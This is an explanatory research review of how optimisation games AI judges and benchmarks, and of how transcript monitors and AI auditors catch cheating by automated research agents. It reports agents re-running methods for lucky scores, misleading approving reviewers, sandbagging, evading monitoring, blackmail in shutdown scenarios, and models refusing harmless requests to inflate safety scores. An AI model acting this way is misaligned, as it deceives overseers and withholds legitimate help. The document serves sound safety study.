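A judge's agreement with human labels can be overestimated even before anyone optimises against it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers tuned its instructions on 15 cases until it matched human labels on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 cases, it matched only 51.9%. If it still matched 12 of the first 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or about 41%.

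A second AI judge cannot replace experts either. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 93.6% of agents' runs when deciding whether the agent had cheated. Each judge matched the human label on only 19 of 25 usable cases from a sample chosen to be difficult. Because of that selection, the result is not a fair estimate of their overall accuracy, but it shows that two judges can make the same mistakes.

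A bigger problem is that optimisation changes the outputs. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school maths problems and rewarded them when a judge model, which did not see the correct answers, accepted their solutions. With one judge, the share of answers accepted on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

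The strongest judge did better but also deteriorated. It accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start of training and 47% late in training. One wrong solution it accepted, from the larger model, was right at every step except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. An expert would have been right to approve this judge on ordinary answers, but that approval would not have covered the answers that training later produced.

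Wang found that judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong at the start were generally fooled less. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found nearly the reverse. Their two judges were 97.9% and 93.3% accurate on ordinary answers. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs, but the less accurate judge in only one run.

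The kind of error probably explains the difference. In Wang's experiment, models exploited the judges with plausible wrong solutions, which the initial accuracy test also contained. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the exploits were empty answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Ordinary samples hardly ever include such answers, so a judge's accuracy on those samples is weak evidence of how it treats empty ones.

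Lyu and colleagues therefore propose a different check before training. They measure how often the model produces each kind of bad answer and how often the judge accepts it, and multiply the two:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

A pattern produces about $N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$ undeserved rewards per training step, where $N$ is the number of responses in the step, $\hat p$ is the share of responses that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time produces about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 1% of responses produces about 2.3, so the model should learn the first pattern sooner.

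Models exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The pattern they exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs and the highest false-positive rate in only six. But the researchers had to plant the bad patterns in the models beforehand, because the original model almost never produced them. The check also covers only patterns that someone has already listed.

Another option is to test the judge on outputs from models that have already learned to hack a reward. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) took half of its validation sample from optimised models that hacked in less than 60% of cases, and half from models that did so more often. Measured against the labels of two human annotators, the judges had a precision of 0.91 (91% of the cases they flagged were real) and a recall of 0.86 (they flagged 86% of the real cases). These figures come from only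 15 items per comparison. Before a long run, a laboratory could get similar outputs by running a short search against the judge and asking experts to grade the outputs it scored highest.

### Whether early checks still help after optimisation

A metric can pass all these tests and still fail once an agent optimises it, because the tests use existing methods and outputs and the agent searches for new ones. Wang's strongest judge was a reasonable choice on the evidence available at the start, as were the central banks' monetary targets. Passing may even do harm if it leads a laboratory to trust a high score it would otherwise have questioned.

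Many failures are simple enough to detect without a theory of optimisation. If an agent that does nothing outscores a working one, the benchmark is faulty, and a laboratory that finds this out first avoids wasting a long run on it. Removing the easy exploits also makes later results easier to interpret, because a high score then has fewer possible explanations.

The early measurements also provide a baseline. Before training began, Wang measured how many wrong answers the judge accepted, so we know that it deteriorated. Without that figure, we could not tell whether the later rate of 47% was a fault the judge had from the start. A correlation with expert ratings or a control with random labels can also serve as a baseline, provided that the laboratory repeats the test on the winning methods.

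Repeating the audit once at the end may not be enough. In three of Lyu and colleagues' runs with two planted patterns, the model first learned the pattern that the exposure score had predicted, but the other had replaced it by the end of training. The first pattern had become so common that it no longer earned more reward than the average response, so the second, which the judge accepted more often, had an advantage. The starting model's exposure scores alone could not have predicted this switch, so a laboratory would have to measure exposure again during training.

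## Testing gains on measures the optimiser never saw

Repeating an audit on the winning methods can show that a metric has deteriorated, but not whether a gain extends beyond the metric. To find that out, a laboratory needs a transfer test, which applies a finished method to a dataset, model or kind of evaluation that provided no feedback during the search. Wen and colleagues tested two methods this way on two new tasks. The fullest transfer test so far is the ten-failure study that Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, which used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8.

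### How the agents worked

A team of five agents worked on each failure, after four other agents had surveyed the literature for them. Each of the five then repeated a cycle for up to 48 hours, or until its results stopped improving:

1. The agent reads the survey and the team's leaderboard, and proposes a training method.
2. It writes a short paper on the method before it has any results.
3. It trains the target model, which has between 2 and 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
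4. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result on the leaderboard.

Wen and colleagues' agents extracted labels, which is much harder when an agent must submit a trained model, because it cannot easily change the model's answer to a single question it has never seen. The agents that submitted models knew which benchmarks they were optimising for and the model's starting scores, but they saw no test examples. They were also not allowed to train on benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour.

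### Why the score was a geometric mean

For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the headroom closed (the share of the distance to a perfect score) on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean:

$$G = (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$$

Here $c_i$ is the headroom closed on benchmark $i$, and $G$ is zero if any benchmark stays at or below its starting score. These examples with three benchmarks show how it differs from an ordinary average:

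| Headroom closed on each benchmark | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 63% | 43% |
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |

A small gain on benchmark $i$ raises $G$ by $G/(nc_i)$ times that gain, so the agent raises $G$ most by working on its weakest benchmark. In the second row, one more point raises $G$ by about 1.4 points on the weakest benchmark but by only 0.16 on either of the others.

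The best method for sycophancy, for example, closed 68% of the headroom on a test of whether the model gives biased feedback and 33% on a test based on personal dilemmas, but its overall score was 26%. That implies it closed about 8% on the third benchmark. An ordinary average would have been about 36% and would have hidden the small gain on that benchmark.

The geometric mean is also sensitive to noise near zero. Suppose a method closes half of the headroom on two benchmarks and has no effect on a third, which has 200 questions and a starting score of 50%. Its true overall score is zero. If sampling error raises the third result by one standard error, or about 7% of the headroom, the overall score rises to 26%.

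Nor does a geometric mean protect against an unwanted change that raises every benchmark, such as refusing almost every request.

### Results on new benchmarks, audits and larger models

The agents raised the score for all ten failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the paper published by Anthropic, give the headroom that the winning methods closed:

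| Alignment failure | Headroom closed | What the held-out benchmark tested | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks (wording that gets past a model's refusals) | 67% | New jailbreaks and a different grader | 1.8× |
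| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes and new occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation left out of the search | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pushback | 2× |

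The researchers chose held-out benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the optimised ones but used different material. For instance, lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie are both deceptive, but fixing one behaviour may not fix the other. Training on the first and testing on the second would therefore confuse whether the method generalises with whether it also treats a different problem.

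For each of the ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. The size of a gain is harder to interpret, because some held-out benchmarks were much closer to the optimised ones than others. The prompt-injection methods had to work in a new format, while the power-seeking methods only had to work in new games.

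For the second test, the researchers ran each selected method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. This is good evidence that the methods did not depend on quirks of one small model. It is weaker evidence about the models that companies deploy, since the largest model in this test had only 14 billion parameters.

The third test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. An auditor model receives a short instruction, invents a scenario and holds a conversation with the model under test. A judge model then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The audits ran for one, three or five turns, and the agents' methods beat the untrained model for almost every combination of failure and length.

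Petri differs from the optimised benchmarks in format and scenarios, so a method cannot pass by fitting the benchmarks' style of question. But the researchers wrote Petri's instructions to draw out the same behaviour that the benchmarks measure. The agents, auditor and judge were also all Claude models, so they may share blind spots.

Capable models may also notice that they are being audited. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes meant to make the scenarios more realistic, which together reduced signs of this awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. The changes also made some opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them, which can make a model look safer than it is. Audit awareness probably mattered little for the small models in the main study.

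### Does a higher score predict a better audit?

For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, because auditing only the winners cannot show whether the optimised score was a good guide throughout the search. They used 100 conversations per method and included only methods that had passed the capability check and scored above zero.

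| Method | Petri score for deception | Petri score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle of the leaderboard | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement in audit results came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. Above the middle, the result for prompt injection improved by only 0.4 points, and the result for deception did not improve. The lowest-ranked deception method left the model significantly worse than no training, even though its optimised score was positive.

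Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may stop providing useful signal after a certain point, small models trained for 30 minutes may be unable to get much safer, or the returns may diminish steadily without reaching a limit. Selecting methods that scored well by chance could also contribute. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell these explanations apart. The two failures also had some of the highest optimised scores, so the pattern may differ for a failure like sycophancy.

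These data show no clear overoptimisation. The winning method on deception had a slightly worse audit score than the middle method, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The optimised score was useful for discarding poor methods but only a weak guide for choosing among good ones.

Two further runs show that methods with the same score can behave very differently, and that a higher-scoring method can do worse in the audit. Chen and colleagues repeated the searches on sycophancy and power seeking, but allowed agents to train only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. For power seeking, the winners of the new and original searches both closed 41% of the headroom, but the new winner was far safer in the audit. For sycophancy, the new winner scored higher than the original (34% against 23% after a similar number of attempts) but did worse in the audit, where it was barely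 safer than the untrained model. With only one extra run per failure, these results don't show whether novelty helps or harms.

### Optimising only one benchmark

If optimising against several benchmarks makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one, optimising against a single benchmark should produce methods that transfer less well to others. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving one team only Open Prompt Injection, one of the three benchmarks in the prompt-injection set, and then scoring the winning method on the other two.

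| Benchmark | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (optimised) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

The two Tensor Trust tests use attacks that people wrote for an online game. The method did not help on either test and made the model more vulnerable on one. Chen and colleagues conclude that it had learned surface features specific to one benchmark.

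The method did almost as well on InjecAgent as on the benchmark it was optimised for, so that conclusion is too strong. InjecAgent tests agents that use tools, so the method had clearly learned something that carried over to a different format. InjecAgent was also the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection. If the researchers had used only that test, they would have concluded that the method generalised well and missed the failures on Tensor Trust. One successful transfer test can therefore be misleading even when the test looks very different from the optimised benchmark.

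A larger experiment on jailbreaks had three teams of eight agents, each optimising a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods and scored 453 of them. This is the headroom closed by the best method of the median agent in each team:

| Benchmark the team optimised | Headroom closed on it |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

The researchers then tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not optimised for. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change in score was at most 0.03 in either direction for every team. Each winner improved on one of the three benchmarks and got worse on the other two. Large gains on a well-known jailbreak benchmark therefore came with no general improvement in resistance to jailbreaks.

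Optimising one benchmark also favoured unhelpful models. The researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, these rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom, while accepted methods closed 28.6%. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Some of the rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests, below the required minimum of 58%.

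Chen and colleagues recommend optimising as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which ones will produce a general improvement. The experiments support using more than one, but they do not show how many are enough. The drawback is that any benchmark used to guide the search can no longer serve as an independent test.

### Weak points in the evidence

For each failure, the researchers took the top three methods on the leaderboard and used the one with the best held-out score for the Petri audits and the larger models. The held-out benchmark was therefore not completely independent of the chosen methods. The researchers acknowledge that it served as a validation set for that choice, and they treat Petri as the real test because they did not use its results to select anything.

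The resulting bias is probably small. If three methods are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of the three scores about 0.85 standard errors too high on average. On a benchmark with 200 questions and a score near 50%, that is about three percentage points. This bias does not affect the claim that the top method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks, because the researchers chose that method by its leaderboard position alone.

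The 26% to 96% figures have a larger bias because each is the highest of typically around 150 noisy scores. Anthropic reports that repeated runs on deception closed 85% of the headroom on average, compared with 82% in the main run, so the search reliably reaches about that score. But each run's score is also a maximum, so averaging across runs does not remove the bias.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the comparison used the benchmarks that the agents had optimised, so it does not show whether the agents' methods transfer better than the human ones.

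All ten winning methods passed the capability check, but each also lowered the model's score for following instructions. Any one of these drops could be noise. Ten drops out of ten, like ten held-out gains out of ten, are hard to explain by chance, although several of the failures share a base model. The winning method for reward hacking, which had the highest score of all, also reduced accuracy on school maths problems by 10 points.

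The check covered only three abilities, so it would have missed harm to other abilities. Nobody tested whether the safety gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A company would normally want both tested before using such a method.

### When the audit becomes the target

Petri could serve as an independent test in the main study because the agents received no feedback from it. In three further experiments, Chen and colleagues had the agents optimise the Petri score itself, partly because a single audit can measure many failures at once.

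The first two used larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Twelve agents worked on each for a week, trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour together. An ordinary geometric mean would be zero whenever one of the ten failed to improve, so the researchers used

$$\frac{k}{10}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} c_i\right)^{1/k}$$

where $k$ is the number of behaviours that improved and $c_1$ to $c_k$ are the shares of headroom closed on those behaviours. This score is more forgiving. A method that closes 20% of the headroom on nine behaviours and makes the tenth worse still scores 18%. The researchers therefore rejected any method that made a behaviour significantly worse. They also rejected models that became incoherent, showed more awareness of being tested, or refused more harmless requests than before.

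The limit on refusals had the greatest effect. On the 32B model, the best accepted method scored 21.6% and the best rejected one scored 48.0%. The rejected method did better on nine of the ten behaviours, but it refused many more harmless requests. Of the 73 methods rejected in that run, 69 exceeded the limit. Without the limit, the agents would have produced a model that looked much safer in the audit mainly because it was less willing to help.

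The winning methods also barely passed the check on side effects. The rule rejected a method if the whole confidence interval for its refusal score lay above 1.024, and the winner's interval ran from 1.024 to 1.071. The winner on the 72B model passed by 0.001. When a search tries hundreds of methods, some of those that barely pass a check will have passed by luck. A laboratory should therefore remeasure both the gains and the side effects of the winning method on fresh data.

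In the third experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could choose only the training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the headroom. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%.

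This result is impressive for so little data, but it does not show that the two models are almost equally well aligned. The 65% is the best of more than 50 scores on the same audit that guided the search, and Chen and colleagues report no held-out test for this experiment. The released model's training also had to prepare it for situations that the audit does not cover. The researchers say that the result applies only to the ten failures they measured.

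Models noticing that they are being tested is also a bigger concern with one as capable as Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected methods that increased this awareness, but the judge could detect it only in what the model wrote. Anthropic expects more realistic scenarios to also reduce awareness the model doesn't mention, but has no firm evidence of how much.

### A smaller experiment with a holdout set

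In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that had been altered to stop it refusing requests, and asked it to make the model safe again. GPT 6.1 Sol could test its models on 338 development questions as often as it liked, but it could use the other 337 questions only after it had committed to a final model.

The agent worked for 12 hours, training each new model from the same starting point. Its score combined several aims, including refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. A separate rule excluded any model that refused harmless requests more than five percentage points more often than the starting model did. These are the results on the holdout questions, each of which an AI judge graded three times:

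| Measure | Google's official model | Altered model | Agent's final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |
| Harmful requests assisted | 3.9% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.3% | 0% | 7.2% |

The gain in safety transferred very well, and the final model helped with fewer harmful requests than Google's own version. But the model broke the five-point rule on the holdout questions. A single combined score of 93.3 would not have shown this failure.

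The breach may be partly due to chance. The model was 2.2 points over the limit, and the refusal rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points because the harmless part of the holdout set had only 116 different questions. Either way, the model's compliance with the limit was less secure than the development results had suggested.

The holdout questions came from the same two benchmarks as the development questions, XSTest and StrongREJECT, so they can show whether the agent had fitted particular questions but not whether the model would resist other kinds of attack. This limit matters because, among Chen and colleagues' jailbreak teams, the one that optimised StrongREJECT made large gains on it but none on average elsewhere.

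### How different a test should be

A useful transfer test keeps the property people care about and changes as much else as possible. New questions from the same source can detect memorisation and lucky scores. A new source, format or grader can also detect methods that rely on the benchmark's style. Testing a method on a new model shows whether it depends on the model used in the search.

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) compared two of these levels using *A3*, their automated system for repairing safety failures. For sycophancy, the system held back the categories of generated questions that differed most from its training data, and the repaired model failed on about 5% of these questions. On an established sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests are not equally difficult, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a laboratory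 that had used only its own questions would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

The test also has to differ from the training data, which is easy to overlook when agents create the data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied evaluations that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 85 million tokens of similar scenarios, with carefully reasoned responses, reduced this to about 1%.

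A much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens worked as well. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude is never in the tempting situation itself. The model trained on this dataset also did best on a separate automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the evaluation, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

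Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to an evaluation makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Scores on the evaluation stay good but are no longer a good guide to behaviour in other situations. A benchmark can lose its value in this way without anyone formally optimising against it, if the training data comes to resemble it.

### How often developers can use a test

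The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that choosing models with a test does much less damage than training them to pass it. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas for training a model, only 100 of which would produce an aligned one, and a test that passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The test would pass 90 of each, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This remains true if the laboratory tries ideas at random until one passes.

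If the laboratory instead trains each model to pass, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to do so, nearly all the models will pass. The chance that a passing model is aligned then falls back towards 10%. The post presents this result as likely but not proven, since it depends on how training changes the model.

An automated researcher falls somewhere between these cases. Each score influences its next proposal, so its ideas are not chosen at random, but it does not adjust a model directly to pass the test. Its ideas may also share the same weakness. One reader of the post objected that alignment ideas probably succeed or fail together, and the ten-failure study partly supports this. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique. If that technique can game a test, trying 200 variations of it provides little extra protection.

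Even when scores do not guide new ideas, choosing the highest one exaggerates the result. The table shows by how much for equally good methods with independent errors, on a test with 200 questions and a true score of 50%:

| Methods compared on the test | Average overstatement of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points |
| 50 | 8.0 points |
| 150 | 9.4 points |

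Using a test to choose among a few finalists therefore does little harm and often leads to a better choice, but using it to rank every candidate does much more harm. A laboratory could sensibly use several measures to guide the search, another to choose among the finalists, and at least two quite different ones to test only the chosen method. The InjecAgent result is the reason for having more than one final test.

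The laboratory should also decide beforehand what it will do if the method fails. Skye and Eam reported their model's failure on the refusal rule and left the result as it was. If they had picked another model that passed, the holdout set would have become a second development set. New tests can be hard to find. For some of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues could not find a separate benchmark to hold out, so they split an existing one in two.

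## Reading the research as well as the score

A laboratory that has run out of new tests can still examine how an agent got its score. Anyone who opened Codex's first programs for the Quran app would have seen the memorised verse numbers, even without held-out recordings. The amount of material makes this kind of checking difficult. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, and the transcript of one research run (the record of what an agent wrote, ran and saw) can exceed a million characters.

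Some faults can be found only by reading the research. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build difficult benchmarks and measured difficulty by how badly other models scored on them. A low score could mean that a benchmark was hard or impossible, so AI reviewers also read each version. One version had the lowest score so far, 47.4 out of 100, but the reviewers rejected it as infeasible. The agent went back to an earlier version and eventually reached 43.5 with a benchmark that passed every check.

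### Papers written before the results

The ten-failure study fixed part of the record in advance by requiring each agent to write a "mini-paper", without results, before training a model. The paper gave the reasons for the method, cited at least five earlier works, and described the training objective, data and settings.

1. An AI monitor reads the agent's code and checks that it follows the study's rules on training data, which also forbid generating data with a larger model.
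2. Another monitor compares the code with the mini-paper. It rejects the method if the two differ materially, or if the paper omits a detail that a reader would need to repeat the run.
3. The approval covers only that exact code. If the agent edits it, the agent needs a new approval, and the evaluator refuses to score anything unapproved.
4. When the result arrives, the system posts it with the original paper, word for word.

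Freezing the papers before scoring stops an agent from getting a good score and then making up a reason for it, but it does not remove luck. One of 150 methods will still come first partly by chance, and its paper will look like a successful prediction. Requiring each agent to forecast its score as well would show whether the agents' explanations predict anything.

The mini-papers also let people study the whole search. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the complexity of every method, and found that complexity rose over time for all ten failures. More complex methods scored higher, but mostly because both complexity and scores rose as the search went on. Among methods from the same stage, the correlation weakened or reversed. Some of the parts that agents added may therefore have contributed nothing.

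### What a transcript monitor found

After each run, a monitor scanned every transcript, including the reasoning that agents wrote before acting. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious transcript in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601, or 2.4%:

| What the agent did | Transcripts | Share of the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score | 26 | 67% |
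| Built training data that imitated a benchmark | 10 | 26% |
| Tried to mislead the reviewer that approves methods | 8 | 21% |

The numbers add up to more than 39 because some transcripts fit more than one category. One agent described its repeated runs as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. The study reported none of the 39 as its best method.

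The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, since nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed. The agents ran on the same model that confirmed the cases, so they may share its blind spots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection", and they expect an agent that cared more about reward to do more damage.

Reading transcripts one at a time can also miss failures that become visible only when a reader compares several records, as Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. For example, one re-run with a new random seed is good practice, and only a reader who sees twenty in a row can tell that the agent is repeating the run until it gets a high score.

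A transcript may also fail to show whether an attempt to cheat changed the score. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 transcripts and found reward hacking in 314 of them, but the ordinary records were almost never enough to establish that an attempt had affected the score. A laboratory needs to know this to decide which results to discard. *BenchShield* proposes recording what happens inside the scoring process as well as what the agent does.

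### One command among hundreds

AI readers are good at detecting obvious cheating on short tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on programming problems where they could cheat by hardcoding the test cases or editing the test files. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting the unambiguous cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

Long research runs are harder. Li and colleagues built a benchmark called HackBench from agents' work on 13 machine-learning tasks, including a version of the weak-to-strong task that Wen and colleagues had used. The agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, so most of the hacks are artificial:

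1. The researchers took a real transcript and chose a type of hack, such as training on the test set or changing the scorer so that it counts only the best run.
2. A language model inserted commands that carry out the hack.
3. It then updated the later outputs that those commands would have affected, so that the transcript remained consistent.
4. Two other models checked the result, and people settled their disagreements.

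This produced 128 transcripts, and another 41 contain hacks that agents committed on their own. The median transcript has 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. A monitor has to name the exact commands, so precision measures how many of the named commands are right and recall how many of the hack's commands it found. The $F_1$ score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

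These are the results for four of the eight models, as percentages:

| Monitor | $F_1$ | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 65.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 68.6 | 54.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 33.0 | 37.4 |

The average $F_1$ can be lower than both average precision and average recall because the researchers calculated $F_1$ for each transcript before averaging. A monitor that finds the only hacking command in a transcript but also names one innocent command has an $F_1$ of 67% for that transcript.

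The test is stricter than many audits need to be. A monitor that names the command next to the hack gets no credit, although a person who checked that command would probably find the problem. But every transcript contains a hack, so HackBench cannot be used to measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent. The natural hacks may also be easier than average to find, because GPT-5.6 Sol did the initial screening and any hack it missed never entered the benchmark.

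These scores may soon be out of date. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI checkers on finished papers that evaluate public policies. The share of errors that the best checker found rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The 99% applies to papers with a single error, and a finished paper is much shorter than the transcript of a research run, but progress on long transcripts could be similarly fast.

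### Why most alarms can be false

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured false alarms directly. They gave five models transcripts in which METR's human reviewers had already labelled misbehaviour. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts, though they might have complied with different instructions.

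A news report on the study, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, says that GPT-5, as the auditor, detected about 98% of reward hacking. It also gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, which would mean that only 40% of the flags were real.

An auditor this good can produce mostly false alarms because honest runs greatly outnumber dishonest ones. Let $p$ be the share of runs with cheating, $d$ the share of those that the auditor flags, and $f$ the share of honest runs that it flags. Then

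$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose that 2.4% of runs contain cheating, as the monitor in the ten-failure study found, and that an auditor detects 98% of those runs with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of 1,000 runs, 24 contain cheating, and the auditor flags nearly all of them. It also flags about 98 of the 976 runs without cheating, so only about one in five of its 121 or so flags is correct.

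| False-alarm rate | Real flags if 2.4% of runs contain cheating | Real flags if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 52% |
| 5% | 33% | 69% |
| 1% | 71% | 92% |

The low rate of cheating is realistic for some kinds of work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that around 2% contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success. A similar share contained severe attempts to evade monitoring.

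A second auditor can check the flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 70% of the flags confirmed by both would be real. But two AI auditors' mistakes are probably correlated, so the improvement would be smaller.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where someone has to catch nearly every case, but that they are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate corrects for the auditor's errors. If the auditor flags a share $q$ of all runs, then

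$$p = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

In the example, $q$ is 12.1% and the formula recovers the true rate of 2.4%. But the laboratory must know the false-alarm rate accurately. If it assumes a false-alarm rate of 10% when the actual figure is 11%, the estimate rises to 3.5%.

Another approach, used in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), avoids false alarms by planting shortcuts in computer tasks and recording whether an agent uses them. It misses any shortcut that the designers did not plant, so the measured rate is a minimum. This makes it good for comparing how readily different agents cheat, but less useful for deciding whether a particular research result is sound.

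Auditors can also learn to exploit the metric they are trained on. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for concerning findings or for detecting planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by including models with nothing to find, without which false alarms rose. The experiment tested audits of models, but an auditor of research runs would need honest runs in its training for the same reason.

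### Questioning agents during a run

Arcadia found out what its agents were pursuing partly by asking them. During a run, its researchers copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy about its current goal, so the original agent never saw the question. Another model then rated the answer and the agent's recent behaviour from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the intended outcome). The researchers could also do this after the run, using saved conversations.

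Drops in the rating led the researchers to the agents that were copying rivals or resubmitting near-duplicates. High ratings were useful too. The researcher in charge had dismissed the repeat of the essay task as worthless, but the questioning revealed periods of real work, including one in which agents used outside AI models to test their claims.

Arcadia warns against relying heavily on an agent's answers, since it may lie. The question can also influence the answer, because an agent asked whether it would behave differently without competition can infer what worries the questioner. In a sandbagging exercise by the UK's AISI, prompts meant to make models admit to underperforming did not reliably separate dishonest models from honest ones. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity looked more promising.

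An agent's admission still helps a reviewer know where to look, but a denial is much less useful. The best way to check either is to read the agent's output. If an agent reports that it is gathering new evidence but its last ten submissions differ only in wording, the submissions are better evidence of what it is doing than the report.

### What readers miss

People who read research records tend to find what they expect, as Arcadia's researcher did in the concept-learning task. Arcadia suspects that researchers who already have a view of a run will ask an AI to search the transcripts for whatever fits that view. Having reviewers judge a transcript before they see its score would remove one source of bias.

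AI reviewers have a similar weakness. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts to examine and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol often "uncritically" adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also did not guard against possible deception by its analysis agents.

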